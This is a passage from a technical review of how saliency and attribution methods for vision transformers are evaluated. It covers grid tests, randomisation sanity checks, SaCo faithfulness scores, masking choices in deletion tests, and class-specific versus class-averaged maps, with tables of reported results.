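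DiFull is a better test of whether a map follows the network's connections, but a weaker test of class-specificity. Gradient methods scored almost perfectly because the gradients in the disconnected cells are zero. Positive-only LRP should also pass, even if it gives every class within a cell the same map, because relevance cannot reach the disconnected cells.

Transformers make the original grid test harder to interpret, since attention lets every cell affect every other from the first layer. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, report that no method applied to an ordinary trained ViT located the right image well. They propose B-cos transformers, which replace the usual layers with ones that reduce, for any given input x, to a single matrix W(x). The map for class k is then

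c_k(x) = [W(x)]_k ⊙ x,

where [W(x)]_k is the row of the matrix for class k. The contributions add up to the logit, and each class has its own row. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports close to perfect grid scores for such maps, better than any method achieved on the corresponding ordinary networks. This shows that a network can rely mainly on the right cell, but not that ordinary ViTs do, so their low scores could come from the model, the attribution method or both.

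Some of the difficulty may come from how a ViT processes images. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, found that cutting images into patches and routing information through attention leave grid-like patterns in pixel-level maps. These patterns change little between images, so they probably change little between classes too, and would add similar scores to the wrong cells whatever the class. To reduce them, DAVE averages over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, which keeps the parts of a map that move with the picture.

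### Randomised weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, either cumulatively across layers or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't help someone debug the model, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a second check, which compares the model with one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. For some methods, a similarity measure detected a change even though the maps looked much the same.

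These checks change the model and keep the class fixed, so a class-agnostic map can pass most of them. Rollout's map, for example, changes when the attention weights change. Randomising only the final classification layer is the exception, because it leaves rollout's map unchanged. That step replaces every class's weight vector, so it is close to the random-logit test.

The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects and trained one model to name a digit and another to name a shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined each model's answer, and both produced maps visibly different from those of a random model. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original checks and, according to Gu and colleagues, hardly depends on the class. These findings are compatible because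 the two models have different weights, and a method can reflect differences between models even if it doesn't reflect differences between classes within one model.

### Faithfulness scores and random maps

Passing a test that a random map can also pass is probably weak evidence of class-specificity. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual removal tests often have this weakness. On three image datasets, random scores sometimes did better than established methods, including Transformer Attribution. In one example, masking the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the ranking came from Transformer Attribution, raw attention or random numbers.

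Part of the problem is that these tests mask pixels cumulatively. By the time they mask the lowest-scoring pixels, the rest of the image is already gone, so they can't measure those pixels' separate effect. Wu and colleagues proposed SaCo, which divides the pixels into groups from highest to lowest score and masks one group at a time. For each pair of groups, SaCo adds the difference between their scores if masking the higher-scoring group lowered the confidence at least as much as masking the other, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a result between −1 and 1, and random maps have an expected value of 0.

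Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and masking them lowers the confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so the difference between their scores, 3, is subtracted. The other two pairs are in the right order, so their differences, 5 and 2, are added. Dividing the total by the sum of the three differences gives (−3 + 5 + 2)/10 = 0.4.

The table gives averages over three vision transformers on ImageNet.

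| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

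The second Chefer method outperformed the first, Transformer Attribution, at every group size. Englebert and colleagues also found it more stable. On their measure for the ViT, small changes to the image altered the second method's maps by 0.08, compared with 0.75 for the first. However, the first method did better in the pointing game, so neither is clearly better overall.

Multiplying attention by its gradient raised the ten-group SaCo score from 0.184 to 0.378 in the last layer, and from 0.245 to 0.456 when the method combined all layers. Wu and colleagues link this gain to class-specific information. But SaCo evaluates explanations only for the predicted class, so a class-agnostic map with the right scores for that class would get a perfect score. The gradient might help simply by showing which patches' values affect the output.

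### Masked images unlike the training data

Removal tests can also mislead because a picture with black or grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. The filling can also resemble another class. As Englebert and colleagues point out, this lowers the target's softmax probability even if the target's own evidence is intact.

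Their results show how much the filling matters. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for a ViT, so higher is better.

| Filling | TIS | Transformer Attribution | Generic Attention Explainability | Rollout | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Black | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
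| Blur | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Integrated Gradients went from far behind the Chefer methods to well ahead of them when the fill for removed pixels changed to blur. In one deletion test, it removed pixels scattered over a picture of a bird, and the model's score fell quickly although the bird was still easy to see. TIS covered the bird but needed more steps to lower the score. The deletion test therefore favored the map that disrupted the model fastest over the one that best showed where the bird was.

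The choice of model can change the ranking too. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Grad-CAM had a better deletion score than gradient-weighted rollout on blood cells for two of the four models and a worse one for the other two, including the standard ViT (0.60 against 0.42, where lower is better). Rollout also did better for the latter two on breast ultrasound. Barekatain and Glocker conclude that Grad-CAM consistently beat rollout, but their tables are less clear.

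A transformer does not need hidden patches to be filled in, because it accepts a sequence of any length. TIS leaves out the tokens of the hidden patches. Attention masking prevents the other tokens from attending to them, which has a similar effect. Leaving out tokens puts no artificial pattern in place of the missing patches. Englebert and colleagues say that it avoids unnatural inputs, but this may be too strong, since a model trained on complete images has rarely seen half of one.

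*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared ways of removing image regions in the deletion test, using a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. With black filling, the deletion score was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for random maps, where lower is better, so the test barely distinguished them. With attention masking, the score was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for random maps.

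The same study measured how much the class information contributed. The researchers averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, which made the maps class-agnostic, and repeated the test with attention masking.

| Method | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
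| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 |

Gradient-weighted rollout, which resembles the second Chefer method, clearly beat ordinary rollout when it could use the class, but lost nearly all its lead after averaging. The researchers conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having the class information rather than from tracing the output better. GMAR hardly changed, as expected from the earlier finding that its maps are almost the same for different classes.

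The averaging also replaced signed gradients with their absolute values, so some of the loss may come from discarding signs. The evidence comes from only one model, which was right on 57% of 116 test scans. Still, comparing each method with a class-agnostic version of itself is a useful addition to a removal test, because it separates the class's contribution from that of the rest of the method. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for either Chefer method on ImageNet.
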